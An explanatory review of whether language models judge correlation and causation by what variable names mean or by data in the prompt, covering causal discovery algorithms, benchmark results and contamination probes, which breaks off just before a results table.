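# Whether Language Models Judge Cause and Correlation by Meaning or by Data

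## What it means to judge a relation by meaning or by data

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People now ask these models questions they used to answer with statistics, such as whether two quantities go together and whether one causes the other. When asked whether smoking causes lung cancer, a model can draw on semantic knowledge, meaning what it learned in training about the things those words refer to. It may also have data, meaning a table of measurements that the user included in the question. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes. Some hold that models judge by the variable names (the labels of the quantities, such as "smoking" or "rainfall") and make little use of the numbers. Others treat the names as a real source of knowledge, and still others find that models combine names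 with data.

Numbers can establish less about causes than most people expect, so a model that answers from the names instead of the numbers is not necessarily cheating.

### Correlation and causation

Two variables are dependent, or correlated in the broad sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses, if learning the value of one changes the probabilities for the other. Otherwise they are independent. Height and shoe size are correlated, since learning that a stranger is tall makes it more likely that they have large feet. Statisticians often express the strength of a correlation as a coefficient between −1 and 1, where 0 means no linear relation.

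X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probabilities. An intervention overrides whatever normally sets a variable and leaves the other causal processes alone. For example, barometer readings and storms are correlated because a barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't bring rain. A randomised drug trial also uses an intervention. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it.

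Now suppose that someone records, on 100 days, whether it rained and whether the street was wet.

| | Wet street | Dry street |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 40 days | 10 days |
| No rain | 10 days | 40 days |

For a two-by-two table the correlation is the product of the two agreeing counts, minus the product of the two disagreeing counts, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals. Here that is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50), or 1,500 / 2,500, which is 0.6. Exchange the labels "rain" and "wet street" and the correlation is still 0.6. In fact the whole table is the same as before. (These counts happen to be symmetric, but exchanging the labels leaves the correlation unchanged in any table.)

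Conditional probabilities do not settle the direction either. If it rains on half the days and the street is wet on 80% of rainy days, both happen on about 40 days in 100. The count is the same if the street is wet on half the days and it rains on 80% of those days. Recording 10,000 days would give a more precise estimate of the 0.6 but no more information about the direction. Ni (2026) makes the general point in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that a larger sample improves our knowledge of a distribution but cannot separate explanations that generate the same distribution.

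People know the direction anyway, because they know that hosing down a street does not make it rain. That knowledge comes from outside the table, and a person who reads the column headings uses it without noticing. If the columns had anonymised names such as X1 and X2, the same person could not tell which one causes the other.

### Causal graphs

With three or more variables, the data can settle more. Drawing causal hypotheses as graphs helps show how much. A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and contains no loops. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. Smoking may be a direct cause of cancer in a graph with only those two variables, but an indirect cause in one that also includes tar deposits. Removing the arrowheads leaves the skeleton, which shows only which variables are directly linked.

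Three variables in a row can form a chain (rain wets the road, and the wet road lengthens braking distances), a common cause (hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and sunburn) or a collider, where two arrows meet at a common effect. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II*, an online tutorial, retells an example of a collider from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a sprinkler comes on at random, independently of rain. Either can wet the grass, so if the grass is wet and the sprinkler is off, it has probably rained. Knowing the common effect makes its two causes dependent, although neither influences the other.

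| Graph | Everyday example (A, B, C) | A and C on their own | A and C, given B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | rain, wet road, braking distance | correlated | independent |
| A ← B ← C | braking distance, wet road, rain | correlated | independent |
| A ← B → C | ice-cream sales, hot weather, sunburn | correlated | independent |
| A → B ← C | sprinkler, wet grass, rain | independent | correlated |

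The general rule for reading independences off a graph is d-separation. The graph implies that two variables are independent, given what is known, if every path between them is blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. A path is blocked if it contains a known variable that is not a collider on that path, or a collider when neither it nor any of its effects is known. Suppose that in the lawn example, wet grass also causes wet shoes. Sprinkler and shoes are correlated, but if you already know the state of the grass, knowing whether the sprinkler was on doesn't help you predict the state of the shoes. Seeing only the wet shoes is enough to make sprinkler and rain correlated, because the shoes are evidence about the grass.

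Going the other way, from independences in the data back to a graph, requires a further assumption called faithfulness, which is that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. This assumption can fail. For example, running burns energy but also makes people eat more. If the two effects on weight cancelled exactly, running and weight would be uncorrelated, and an analyst who assumed faithfulness would wrongly conclude that running has no influence on weight. In linear systems, exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the effects vary smoothly at random. Near-cancellation is the practical concern, because a very weak correlation looks like none in a limited sample. Ni notes that guarantees for finite samples therefore often require the relevant associations to stay some distance from zero.

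The first three rows of the table above have identical entries. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent, and independence tests cannot distinguish them, no matter how accurate the tests or how large the sample. The collider's entries are different, so the data reveal the directions of its arrows. Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same colliders, counting only colliders with no direct link between their two causes.

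This can matter a great deal for action. Suppose that A, B and C form a causal chain in which A has variance 1, B equals A plus independent noise of variance 1, and C equals B plus independent noise of variance 1. All the quantities follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. The variances of A, B and C are then 1, 2 and 3. The covariances, which measure how far two quantities vary together, are 1 for A and B, 2 for B and C, and 1 for A and C. In a second world, B is a common cause with variance 2, A equals half of B plus independent noise of variance ½, and C equals B plus independent noise of variance 1. Every variance and covariance is the same as in the chain, and those numbers, with the averages, determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two worlds produce indistinguishable data. Yet raising A by one unit raises C by one unit in the chain and has no effect on C in the second world.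 Ni works through the general case with slopes b and c and finds that the effect is b × c in the chain and zero in the other two equivalent graphs.

### How algorithms infer causes from measurements

Causal discovery means inferring which variables cause which, traditionally by running algorithms on measurements. Two classic algorithms, PC and GES, are common baselines for language models.

PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is called constraint-based because it treats each independence as a constraint on the graph. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) illustrates the algorithm on a graph with the same shape as the lawn example, in which sprinkler and rain both point to wet grass, and wet grass points to wet shoes. The algorithm starts with all six possible links among the four variables.

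1. It deletes the link between sprinkler and rain, because the two are independent.
2. It deletes the links from sprinkler to shoes and from rain to shoes, because each pair is independent given the state of the grass. Three links remain, all of them touching the grass.
3. It looks for colliders. Sprinkler and rain became independent without any reference to the grass, which is possible only if the grass is their common effect, so both arrows point to the grass.
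4. It orients the last link. An arrow from shoes to grass would create another collider, and the tests in step 2 have ruled that out, so the arrow runs from grass to shoes.

Here PC recovers the whole graph. On a plain chain, it would find the skeleton but leave both links without arrowheads. Full recovery assumes faithfulness, correct results from the independence tests, and no unmeasured common causes. If hidden causes are possible, the pattern of a collider can also arise when A and B share one hidden cause and B and C share another.

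GES (greedy equivalence search) is score-based. It gives each candidate graph a score that rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity. It starts from a graph with no links and repeatedly adds the link that improves the score most. When no addition improves the score, it removes links on the same principle. Chickering (2002) proved in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search* that such a two-phase search finds the right equivalence class as the sample grows without limit, provided that some causal graph captures the independences exactly.

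However, it finds only the right class of graphs, not the right graph within that class. Many common scores are the same for all Markov-equivalent graphs, as Chickering explains in *Learning Equivalence Classes of Bayesian-Network Structures* (2002). In the rain table, "Rain causes wet streets" needs three numbers: the chance of rain, and the chance of a wet street with and without it. "Wet streets cause rain" also needs three numbers and fits the 100 days equally well. Because the two graphs have equal fit and complexity, they get the same score.

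An algorithm has to use more than independences to go further. *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) introduced LiNGAM, which can determine the causal direction even between just two variables. It assumes that each effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent, non-Gaussian noise.

Let X be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and let Y be X plus noise with the same flat distribution. If we fit a line predicting Y from X, the residual (what is left over) is just the noise, which has the same spread whatever X is. If we instead fit a line predicting X from Y, the best slope is ½, and the residual is half the difference between X and the noise. When Y is close to its maximum of 2, X and the noise must both be close to 1, so the residual is close to zero. When Y is 0, the residual can be anything from −1 to 1.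 The residual's spread therefore depends on Y, which shows that this is the wrong causal direction.

A check for correlation would miss this asymmetry because fitting a line always leaves a residual uncorrelated with the predictor, so the test has to be for full independence. If X and the noise are both Gaussian, the residual is independent of the predictor in both directions and the asymmetry disappears. This is a practical problem for LiNGAM because, as Ni observes, noise that is merely close to Gaussian may carry very little information about direction in a limited sample.

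LiNGAM needs continuous measurements, so it can't be used on the rain table. When variables take only a few discrete values and we assume nothing about how causes produce their effects, the data can narrow the graph down only to its Markov equivalence class. Under other assumptions, the data can reveal more. If all the noise terms in a linear Gaussian system have equal variance, the data determine the full graph, but converting one variable from metres to centimetres can break that assumption. Knowing the time order of the variables helps even more. A theorem of Pearl's, presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that the probabilities then determine the whole graph, provided there are no hidden common causes and a few milder conditions hold.

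So an arrow always depends on something besides the measurements. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) write in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* that "no method is assumption-free". Shimizu and colleagues offer tests that can detect some violations of the assumptions, but say that only controlled experiments can verify a causal model. Variable names can supply some of the outside information that the data lack. Anyone who reads "year of birth" and "income at 40" knows which came first, and that time order could complete an unfinished graph. Using such information is not in itself a statistical error, but whether a language model supplies it reliably is a separate question.

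### Two senses of "statistical distribution"

Claims about whether language models follow "statistical distributions" are often ambiguous. The phrase can refer to patterns in the training text, such as how often people write that one thing causes another, or to patterns in the supplied data, such as the values 40, 10, 10 and 40 in the rain table.

There is good evidence that models follow distributions in their training text. In *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) used small models whose training text is searchable. In Dolma, the corpus behind the model OLMo, the statement "smoking causes lung cancer" occurs 13,652 times and the reverse occurs 99 times. They asked OLMo about pairs of variables from several published causal graphs, grouped the relations by how often the corpus states them, and found a correlation of 0.85 between frequency and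 accuracy. Averaging within groups removes much of the scatter, so that figure overstates how predictable any single answer is.

Frequent relations might also be easier for some other reason, so a second experiment gives stronger evidence. Feng and colleagues invented 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted statements of them into documents up to 1,000 times each, and trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy again rose with the number of insertions. The models have about seven billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and current ones may depend less on repetition. But the experiment shows that a model can acquire a causal belief from word patterns alone, without any measurements.

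Semantic knowledge therefore also comes from statistics, those of text. The current dispute is about data supplied in the prompt. When Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) deny in *CausalBN-Bench* that models understand causality from "numerical distributions", they mean rows of measurements supplied this way.

### The routes to an answer

The simplest way to test judgment by meaning is a name-only prompt, which gives the model variable names but no measurements. Feng and colleagues asked "Does X cause Y?" and then "Does Y cause X?", replacing X and Y with real variable names. Any correct answer must come from knowledge of what the names mean or from luck.

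Some researchers add written descriptions of the variables. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026), one language model wrote the descriptions and others judged the causal relations. The first model was instructed to keep the descriptions consistent with the true graph without stating any of its links. A description can still hint at a link, so the paper includes comparisons in which the models are given only the variables' names.

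Another method is to put data in the prompt. Susanti and Färber (2025), in *Can LLMs Leverage Observational Data?*, told a model that it was assisting a lung-disease expert, showed it a sample of rows with a 1 or a 0 for bronchitis and for dyspnoea (shortness of breath), and asked whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither. Like the rain table, two columns of ones and zeros are evidence of whether the conditions go together, but without further assumptions they can't show which causes which. If the model correctly answers that bronchitis causes dyspnoea, it must have got the direction from the names, not the numbers. Susanti and Färber also used prompts with more columns, where a collider could in principle reveal a direction.

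Finally, a model can analyse the numbers by writing and running code instead of by reading them. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the model gets a short story, a data file and a command line with standard statistical software. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases soil erosion, and the permeability of the subsoil, which nobody has measured, affects both irrigation and erosion. The model has to work out from the story which effects the data could reveal, and abstain where the answer is not identifiable, meaning that even perfect knowledge of the distribution of the measured variables would not determine it. The model therefore still gets the causal structure from words, and uses code to estimate the size of the effect.

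A model's answer does not show whether the model judged by meaning or by data. According to Zheng and colleagues, a link that a model adds to a causal graph may come from the dataset, the training text, the wording of the prompt, common scientific belief or invention. These sources are hard to separate once the graph exists, so experimenters have to separate them beforehand by controlling what the model sees. In *Variable names provide priors*, for instance, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models variable names without example values, example values without names, or both. The models had to predict a number, which requires only correlation, but the same design works for questions about causes.

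Most experiments on causal graphs report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of reported links that are true, with recall, the share of true links that the model reported. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the true graph has 8 links and a model reports 10, of which 6 are right, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67. Counting correct verdicts would reward a model for reporting nothing, because most pairs of variables in a typical graph have no direct link. With 20 variables there are 190 pairs, and if 25 of them have links, an empty graph is correct for about 87% of them but has an F1 score of 0.

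A backwards arrow counts as an error when scoring directed links but as a success when scoring the undirected skeleton, so two F1 scores are comparable only if they score the same thing. F1 also doesn't measure how a model reached its answer. A model that had memorised a published graph from its training text would score 1 on it without using any data.

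## The view that variable names are a real source of knowledge

On one view, a language model that answers from variable names is using real knowledge, which makes its answers useful. A doctor who hears that a patient has smoked for forty years similarly expects damaged lungs before looking at any measurements. Measurements often leave open which of two variables causes the other, and knowing what the variables mean can settle it. If this view is right, a model given only the names should do well on relations that people have established by other means, in obscure datasets as well as famous ones.

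### Causes from names

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues made an early case for the view in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). Their prompts gave only the names of two variables and asked which causes the other. One test set was the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of two-column datasets, such as altitude and temperature, for which people know the right direction. It is mainly used to compare algorithms, such as LiNGAM, that look for the direction in the numbers. Feng and colleagues report that GPT-3 and GPT-4 outperformed the best statistical methods on several public datasets.

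The models were given only the variable names and the algorithms only the data, so the comparison tested the two kinds of evidence more than the two kinds of reasoner. Altitude and temperature data show which variable causes the other only under strong assumptions, but anyone who understands the words knows that cooling the air does not make a mountain taller. For familiar pairs like this one, the names contain more information about causal direction than the data do, which is the basic argument for knowledge-based rather than data-driven causal discovery.

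GPT-4 is now several generations old, and two familiar variables make an easy test. Some researchers still test pairs, as in *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (2026), but others have moved on to whole graphs, where a model must decide which of many pairs of variables are directly linked. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2026) uses 26 published networks of 8 to 70 variables, on subjects from crop disease to football. It replaces the original names with aliases that keep the meaning, and pools 18 answers per network from three inexpensive models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini). Half of the prompts also describe the variables. The paper aims to merge the models' graphs with those of algorithms, but it also scores each source alone.

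| | Language models, no data | Algorithms, 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| True links found | 60% | 80% |
| Direction correct, among true links found | 96% | 77% |
| Mean F1 score for the directed graph | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The models missed many links but almost never got a direction wrong, as we would expect if names supply the directions that Markov equivalence prevents the algorithms from inferring from data. The algorithms had favourable conditions because Kitson and Constantinou generated the rows from the reference graphs themselves, without measurement errors or hidden causes. The models also had an advantage, because the structure of every reference graph came from experts or literature reviews. A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with the experts, who may be wrong.

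Only 7% of the models' false links were true links reversed. Another 31% joined a cause to an indirect effect, such as an arrow straight from rain to braking distance, and 30% joined two effects of a common cause. So the models often recognised that two variables were related without knowing whether the link was direct. Two names alone can hardly show this, since directness depends on the rest of the graph.

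The expertise is also patchy. Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, asked GPT-4o for the causal graph of a six-variable network about filtering milk. It scored an F1 of 0.07 without descriptions of the variables and 0.72 with them. On a network about how people walk, it scored 0.18 without descriptions and 0.26 with them, whereas the GES algorithm scored 0.79 from the data. How well a model can use names depends on how informative the names are and on whether people have written much about the subject.

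### Correlations from names

Correlation can be measured from the data alone, so knowledge from names is useful mainly because it is quick to obtain. Trummer (2021), in *Can Deep Neural Networks Predict Data Correlations from Column Names?*, wanted to use it in database software, which plans its work by estimating how many rows each step will produce. Classical methods assume that columns are independent, but "maker" and "model" in a table of cars are obviously not. Checking every pair of columns in a large database takes far more computation than reading the column headings.

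Trummer collected 119,384 pairs of columns from 3,952 datasets on Kaggle, a data-sharing website, with at most 100 pairs from each dataset. He calculated three measures of association for the pairs. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two columns follow a straight line, Spearman's measures how consistently one rises or falls with the other, and Theil's U measures how much knowing one column helps predict the other, even when the columns contain categories instead of numbers. For each measure, he used a threshold to label pairs as correlated or uncorrelated. He then trained small language models on some of the pairs and tested whether they could predict the labels of others from the column names alone.

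Accuracy reached 95% for long column names, but correlated pairs are usually the minority, so a program that always answered "uncorrelated" would be right more often than not. Long names were also the exception, since the typical pair had one word per column. Still, many of the pairs show why predicting correlation from names is feasible. In a football league table, "Points" and "Wins" correlate at 0.99, and in a housing dataset "total_bedrooms" and "total_rooms" correlate at 0.93. "Female_Literate" and "Male_Literate" correlate at 0.98 across Indian districts, presumably because populous districts have more of both. A model can learn that such columns correlate without learning what causes what.

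Psychologists have a similar use for predictions that don't require new data. They have published thousands of questionnaires, many of which measure nearly the same thing under different labels, and comparing them all would take enormous numbers of participants. In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales from text*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) trained a model called SurveyBot3000 to predict how answers to two questionnaire items will correlate. An item is a single statement to agree or disagree with, such as "I am the life of the party", and a scale is a group of items that together measure one trait.

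The model turns each item into a list of 768 numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions. Items with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The predicted correlation between two items is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which also runs from −1 to 1. The off-the-shelf version had trouble with opposites. It rated "I am the life of the party" as slightly more similar to "I keep in the background" (0.35) than to "I make friends easily" (0.32), because all three are about social behaviour. Hommel and Arslan therefore first trained it on about 570,000 sentence pairs to give contradictory sentences negative values. They then trained it on 74,339 correlations from earlier surveys, leaving out the items used for testing.

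The test of the model used new answers from 387 Americans, after careless participants were excluded. Across the 30,135 pairs formed from 246 items, the predicted and observed correlations correlated at 0.59 after an adjustment for sampling error, and at 0.57 without it. For whole scales, the figure was 0.84. Squaring 0.59 and 0.84 shows that the predictions account for about 35% of the variation for items and 71% for scales. Scales are easier to predict because averaging several items cancels out some of the peculiarities of each. For a single pair of items, the typical error was 0.17, and it was larger when the prediction fell between 0 and 0.6, so a researcher who needs to know whether a correlation is 0.2 or 0.4 would still have to collect data.

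Without the two training steps, the figure for items was only 0.33. Much of the success therefore came from earlier survey data, which had taught the model how similarity of meaning translates into similarity of answers. The model still judges without supplied data, but its ability to do so didn't come from general text alone.

General-purpose models can also do the task. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus with 254 laypeople and 272 academics in psychology and related fields at estimating correlations for 249 pairs of personality items. Both models did better than the vast majority of individuals, including the academics. But the median of the academics' estimates for each pair, in which individual errors could cancel, did better than the two models on most measures.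 The models therefore had expertise if that only requires doing better than a typical specialist, though the academics' combined estimates still reflected knowledge that the models' estimates did not.

People answering a questionnaire, however, read the same words as the model. If two statements mean nearly the same thing, anyone who agrees with one will tend to agree with the other, regardless of their psychology. *What are we really measuring?* argues on these grounds that the answers partly reflect language rather than psychological traits. A model could then predict the answers well while knowing little about psychology.

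Cases where similarity in wording does not match the pattern of people's answers help to separate meaning from data. *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026) compared the similarity of 50 personality items with the answers of 874,434 people and found a correlation of 0.46. It also discusses work by Kojima and colleagues on 145 psychiatric symptoms, in which insomnia and physical symptoms formed a group in people's answers but not in the wording. The word "insomnia" does not resemble a description of bodily complaints, and the two probably go together because of how bodies work. *SEMbeddings* notes that language models cannot directly detect social, environmental or genetic influences on how answers vary together. This limitation matters most for methods that only compare meanings. A model trained on medical literature could have learned that poor sleepers often have physical symptoms, despite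 the different wording.

Medical measurements are a better test of that kind of knowledge, because they don't come from patients' answers to a questionnaire. Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, studied lung disease and multiple sclerosis. They described three imaginary patients to a model and asked which of the first two the third resembles more. They didn't ask for a correlation directly, because the answer might repeat a single remembered statement, and because the model might not act on the correlation it gave when making a later decision.

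Suppose the first measurement is FEV1, the volume of air a person can blow out in one second, and the second is DLCO, which measures how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood. Patient 1's FEV1 is half a standard deviation below the mean, and Patient 2's is half a standard deviation above it. Patient 3's FEV1 is exactly at the mean, so FEV1 alone favors neither choice. But the question also gives Patient 3 a high DLCO. If the model associates a high DLCO with a high FEV1, it will tend to choose Patient 2.

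The researchers varied both of Patient 3's values over a grid to measure how much DLCO it takes to offset a given change in FEV1. They then swapped the roles of the two measurements and repeated the process. If one unit of DLCO moves the choice as much as 0.7 units of FEV1, and the ratio after the swap is also 0.7, the product of the two ratios is 0.49, and its square root, 0.7, is the estimated correlation. Multiplying the ratios cancels any difference in the units of measurement. The sign of the correlation comes from the direction in which the answers move.

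The estimate is approximate even in theory. The paper's formulas never give the indirect clue more weight than the direct measurement, so the method should tend to understate a correlation. The prompt may have the opposite effect, since it tells the model that measurements tend to be correlated.

With OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the method gave steadier estimates than direct questions did. Three standard breathing measures correlated with each other at about 0.68 to 0.73. The ratio FEV1/FVC, which falls when airways are obstructed, correlated at −0.48 with a measure of air trapped in the lungs, the direction doctors would expect. Correlations for multiple sclerosis were weaker. Some of the agreement follows from the definitions, because FEV1 is part of the ratio FEV1/FVC. More importantly, Kabus and colleagues judged the estimates by whether they fit established physiology. The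 fit is good evidence that the model has absorbed textbook medicine, but weaker evidence that a hospital would find a correlation close to 0.68 in its own patients.

### Knowledge of the domain or memory of a benchmark

A model can also do well on a published test because the test was in its training text, which researchers call contamination. Kıcıman and colleagues found direct evidence of this for the Tübingen pairs when GPT-4, given part of the data table, reproduced 61% of the rest. GPT-4 didn't need the table to answer that altitude affects temperature, but its score on those pairs can't show whether it drew on the table or on other training text.

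A model may have read thousands of documents that state or imply that smoking causes lung cancer, which will help it with a new dataset about smoking. It may also have read the one paper that contains the answers to a benchmark, which won't help it with any new dataset. The charge that models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training text, covers both kinds of memory, but only memory of the benchmark answers makes a test score misleading about how the model will do elsewhere.

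Feng and colleagues provide the best evidence about the first kind. Repetition made their model more accurate even on relations between invented words, which could not have appeared in any benchmark, so memorised test answers cannot explain the result. Knowledge gained from repetition may be good enough for a user who wants a correct answer about a familiar subject.

The link between frequency and accuracy was weaker in other tests. On two large collections of everyday causal relations, where the models only had to choose the direction of causation, the correlation for OLMo was 0.50 and 0.38, compared with 0.85 on the published causal graphs. For BLOOM, it was 0.61 on one collection and close to zero on the other, although accuracy still tended to rise from one frequency band to the next. Something besides the number of exact mentions must affect accuracy, perhaps including differently worded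 statements that the search missed.

Models can learn from text because text is mostly right. In the two training corpora, correct causal statements were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones. To find out what happens when text is less reliable, Feng and colleagues inserted each invented relation 1,000 times and then added as many as 1,000 statements of its reverse. As the reversed statements became more common, the model answered "yes" less often when asked about the original relation. Denials of the relation had a similar effect. The trend was measured at only four frequencies, but it suggests that names could be misleading evidence when many people repeat a misconception. Names also provide the least knowledge about relations that are rare in text, including the ones a scientist most wants to discover.

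Researchers look for the second kind of memory with contamination probes, which are meant to detect whether a model was trained on a particular benchmark. Batool and colleagues gave three models the name of a dataset and the title of its paper, asked for the number of variables and their names, and counted exact matches.

| Network | Variables | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
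| Sachs | 11 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Cerebral palsy | 11 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gait | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Milk filtration | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coma | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Sachs network, a 2005 map of signalling between proteins, is a standard benchmark in the field. GPT-4o listed all 11 of its variables and one that isn't in it. Batool and colleagues therefore treated the Sachs results as auxiliary and based their main conclusions on the other five networks.

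A model may recall the variables without recalling the causal links between them, so the probe shows exposure to the Sachs benchmark but does not prove that the model remembers the answers. Low recall is even harder to interpret, because a model that fails to reproduce exact labels may still have learned a paper's causal claims from its prose. Batool and colleagues accept that their probe cannot rule out prior exposure.

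Disguising the names is more direct, because it tries to keep their meaning while removing the cues that identify the benchmark. Kitson and Constantinou, for example, changed the variable "asia" to "endemic_travel" in a well-known network about lung disease. On the disguised Sachs network, the language models scored an F1 of only 0.40, while the algorithms scored 0.61. The disguise may have kept the models from using a graph they remembered, or they may never have remembered it. To find out, we would need to test the same models on the original names.

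Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the disguises after seeing the original paper and the correct graph, so they could contain hints about the answers. Kitson and Constantinou had a model audit all 26 networks for recognisable names and causal hints. Neither was associated with a larger benefit from merging the models' graphs with the algorithms' graphs, which is reassuring about the merged results. But the audit did not compare these hints with the models' scores without merging, so it doesn't show whether hints raised those scores.

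KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026), in *DMCD*, used several probes to test whether GPT-5.2 had memorized the papers behind their benchmarks. The researchers work at Causify AI, which develops the system they were testing. In that system, a model drafts a causal graph from descriptions of the variables and then revises it after statistical tests. When they asked GPT-5.2 to complete a distinctive sentence from each benchmark's paper, it made up a wrong ending every time. It also never named the right paper when shown the variables and asked which paper had used them. These failures make word-for-word memory of the papers unlikely, but the model may still have learned facts from them without being able to quote or identify them.

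Their other probes changed the variables' labels. One benchmark, a simulated chemical plant, has a published graph that uses the labels X1, X2 and so on. When GPT-5.2 received only those labels, the system's F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07. This is stronger evidence that the original score depended on the descriptions than that GPT-5.2 had not memorised the graph, as KaPatel and colleagues conclude. Many papers use a variable called X1, so the model may have memorised the graph but been unable to tell from the labels which graph to recall.

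For the other benchmarks, they replaced the names with neutral labels, reworded the descriptions and removed the datasets' names from the prompt. This time the system did almost as well as before or better on most of them. On weather measurements, F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.79. The clearest losses were on data about a computer messaging system, where F1 fell from 0.42 to 0.33 and from 0.61 to 0.49 under two ways of preparing the data. So the system did not need the exact wording to succeed on most of these benchmarks, but it may still have recognised familiar variables in the new descriptions. The statistical tests also contributed to the scores.

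A cleaner test uses answers that did not exist when the model was trained. Hommel and Arslan posted their predictions for pairs of items before they collected the new survey data, so the model cannot have memorised those correlations, though it may have seen the questionnaires, which were already in print. On questions about causes, Feng and colleagues cite Romanou and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on real-world events after January 2022 than on earlier ones. That pattern fits either kind of memory, because a human expert would also do badly on events they had never heard of.

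### Right in general, wrong for a particular population

A model with real domain knowledge and no memory of the benchmark can still give the wrong answer for a particular dataset, because a causal statement such as "rain causes flooding" leaves out the conditions under which it holds. Feng and colleagues point out that it may be true of a monsoon in a city with poor drains and false of light rain in a city with good ones. They asked models about causal relations with and without a scenario describing such conditions. On one group of relations, GPT-4o answered "yes" 69% of the time without a scenario, 92% with a favourable one and 27% with an unfavourable one. The model could use the circumstances when the prompt described them, but a column heading such as "rain" doesn't include them.

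Correlations depend even more on who or what is in the data. If everyone in a study smokes, smoking cannot correlate with anything in that study, although it still causes cancer. The way people select data can also create a correlation that no one would guess from the variable names. Suppose that in the earlier lawn example, rain and the sprinkler each wet the grass on half of all days, independently of each other. In 100 days we would expect 25 with both, 25 with only rain, 25 with only the sprinkler and 25 with neither. Someone who records only the days when the grass is wet will leave out the last group, and in the remaining 75 days the correlation between rain and sprinkler is (25 × 0 − 25 × 25) / √(50 × 25 × 50 × 25), or −0.5. A model that answers "unrelated" based on the two column names would miss this correlation, although its answer is correct for the full 100 days.

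The variation in Hommel and Arslan's results may reflect the same problem. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.75 for items about work but only 0.34 for items about attitudes, possibly because attitudes combine differently in different societies. The validation participants were all Americans, as were those in most of the training studies, so even the higher correlation may not hold elsewhere.

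One remedy is to describe the population in the prompt. Kabus and colleagues told their model about several groups of lung patients, including long-term city smokers, non-smokers exposed to polluted air, and rural patients from an obesity clinic. The model's implied correlations differed between groups by more than chance would explain. The researchers then looked for relations that stayed stable across the groups, reasoning that the effect of a real cause should persist when the population changes, while a spurious association often will not.

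With real patients, applying that principle tests a causal hypothesis against data that could contradict it. Here the populations were only descriptions in a prompt, and every answer came from the same model, so stability across them shows that the model's causal judgments are consistent. Kabus and colleagues therefore describe their causal links as candidates that fit the model's pattern of answers. If the literature contains little about rural patients with obesity, the model has to extrapolate from text about other patients, and only measurements from rural patients with obesity could show that it had extrapolated badly.

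## The view that models combine names with data

On another view, language models roughly use names to form a prior, meaning a belief held before seeing the data, and then revise it using the data. This approach makes sense because knowledge from names can be right in general but wrong for a particular dataset. If this view is right, names should matter most when there is little data, and a model should abandon what the names suggest once enough data contradict it.

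Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, proposed an early version of this view, in which a model's answers fall on a spectrum between recalling knowledge and learning from examples. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 to predict medical insurance costs, used-car prices and Indian students' chances of admission to graduate school, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. The models predicted better with the real column names than with anonymised ones, so they were using the names. When the researchers replaced the answers in the examples with random numbers, predictions got worse, and adding more of these examples made them worse still, so the models must have been learning from the numbers too.

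However, the names and numbers in an ordinary dataset indicate the same relation, so Ma and colleagues object that such comparisons can't show which of the two a prediction was based on. In November 2026 they reported the main evidence for the view that models combine names with data. They first measured how much names help on real data, then built artificial tasks in which the names and numbers don't indicate the same relation.

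### Names help most when data are scarce

Ma and colleagues tested five models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 20 datasets from nine fields, including structural engineering, chemistry and dental anatomy. Each prompt contained up to 100 example rows with their answers, and one new row without its answer. The models had to predict the new row's answer, such as a drug's solubility in water or the width of a tooth. They replied with a single number, without writing out any reasoning or running code.

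The measure of success was R², which compares the squared errors of the predictions with those from always guessing the average. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The last row of the table covers three conventional machine-learning models, which learn from the numbers alone.

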